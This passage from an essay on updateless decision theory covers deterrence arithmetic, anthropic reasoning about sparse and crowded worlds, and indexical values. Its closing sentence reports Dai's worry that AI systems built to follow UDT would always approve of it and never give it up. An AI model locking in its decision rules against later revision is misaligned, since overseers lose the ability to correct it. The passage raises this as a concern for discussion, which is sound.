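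None of the conclusions about past survival or the Great Filter requires anyone to accept a loss for the sake of a world that did not happen. In Finnveden's argument, for example, other civilisations affect the decision because they may exist alongside ours. Deterrence does require accepting such a loss. Suppose a government that would give in after an attack has a 10% chance of being attacked, and one that would retaliate has a 1% chance. An attack loses 100 units, and retaliating loses another 500. The expected loss is 10 units from a policy of giving in and 6 from a policy of retaliating, so an updateless government plans to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, it gives up 500 units for the sake of worlds where its policy prevented an attack. A government that updates can get the same protection only by binding itself in advance to retaliate.

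The case for retaliation is also fragile. If the policy reduced the chance of attack only to 2%, it would be worth −12, which is worse than giving in. It would also be worse than giving in if it reduced the chance to 1% but retaliating lost more than 900 units, and a serious risk of human extinction could easily be a loss that large.

### What people can borrow

Dai's agent can read its own code, so it can treat the links between its decisions and other agents' decisions as a mathematical problem. In 2023, Dai asked how people, who cannot read their own code, are supposed to reason about these links. No one has written down the weights they give to all possible worlds, either.

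People can make some choices with much less. To compare the sparse and crowded worlds, they need only rough odds, which they can base on chemistry and astronomy. They also have to guess how many other civilisations decide as we do, but an error in that guess may not matter. If only one civilisation in ten decides as we do, the expected number of linked decisions falls from 1,000 to 100 in the crowded world and from 1 to 0.1 in the sparse one. Because both fall by the same factor, the comparison still comes out at 3 to 1.

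People's values are harder to fit into the theory. A UDT agent can care more about some of its copies than others, but what it cares about must not change with what it observes. People seem to have what Dai called indexical values, meaning that each person cares especially about whoever turns out to be "me". If somebody were going to make two copies of you tonight, today you would want both to do well, but tomorrow each would put itself first. Dai did not think people with such values should just follow causal decision theory, because anyone who could modify themselves would have a reason to give up both that theory and their indexical values.

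The researcher who had disagreed with Dai about his list compared this conflict to the one between an overly impatient person's present and future selves. On this view, a rational agent would settle both conflicts by negotiating with itself and would end up caring about all its copies. That may be right for an agent who can bargain before being copied, but it gives a copy who already exists and does not care about the others no reason to start caring about them.

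These values can change what a person does to survive. Suppose a woman who cares only about herself can build a shelter that works only in the sparse world or one that works only in the crowded world, again with prior odds of 3 to 1 for the sparse world. If she is psychologically selfish in Armstrong's sense, she goes by the prior and builds the shelter for the sparse world. If she is physically selfish, she gives more weight to the crowded world, where that particular person is 1,000 times as likely to exist, and builds the other shelter. UDT implies that rules such as SIA are preferences, though few people have ever had a reason to form preferences of this kind. Dai asked whether the rules really are preferences and, if so, where those preferences are supposed to come from.

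Surviving three tosses of the possibly deadly coin gives her evidence that it is safe, whatever she thinks about copies. Impartial people can use more of the theory. When they compare ways of improving the far future, they can update on ordinary evidence, leave their own existence and location out of the weights, and count everyone whose decisions are linked to theirs.

Soto pointed out that there are endless theories between never updating and always updating, with no objective measure for choosing among them. Dai did not want to bind himself to any of them. He expected that if he came to follow something like UDT, it would be because he thought it was right at the time, not because he had committed to it earlier. He was even more opposed to letting people build UDT into AI systems, because if agents that follow UDT always approve of it, those systems would never give it up.
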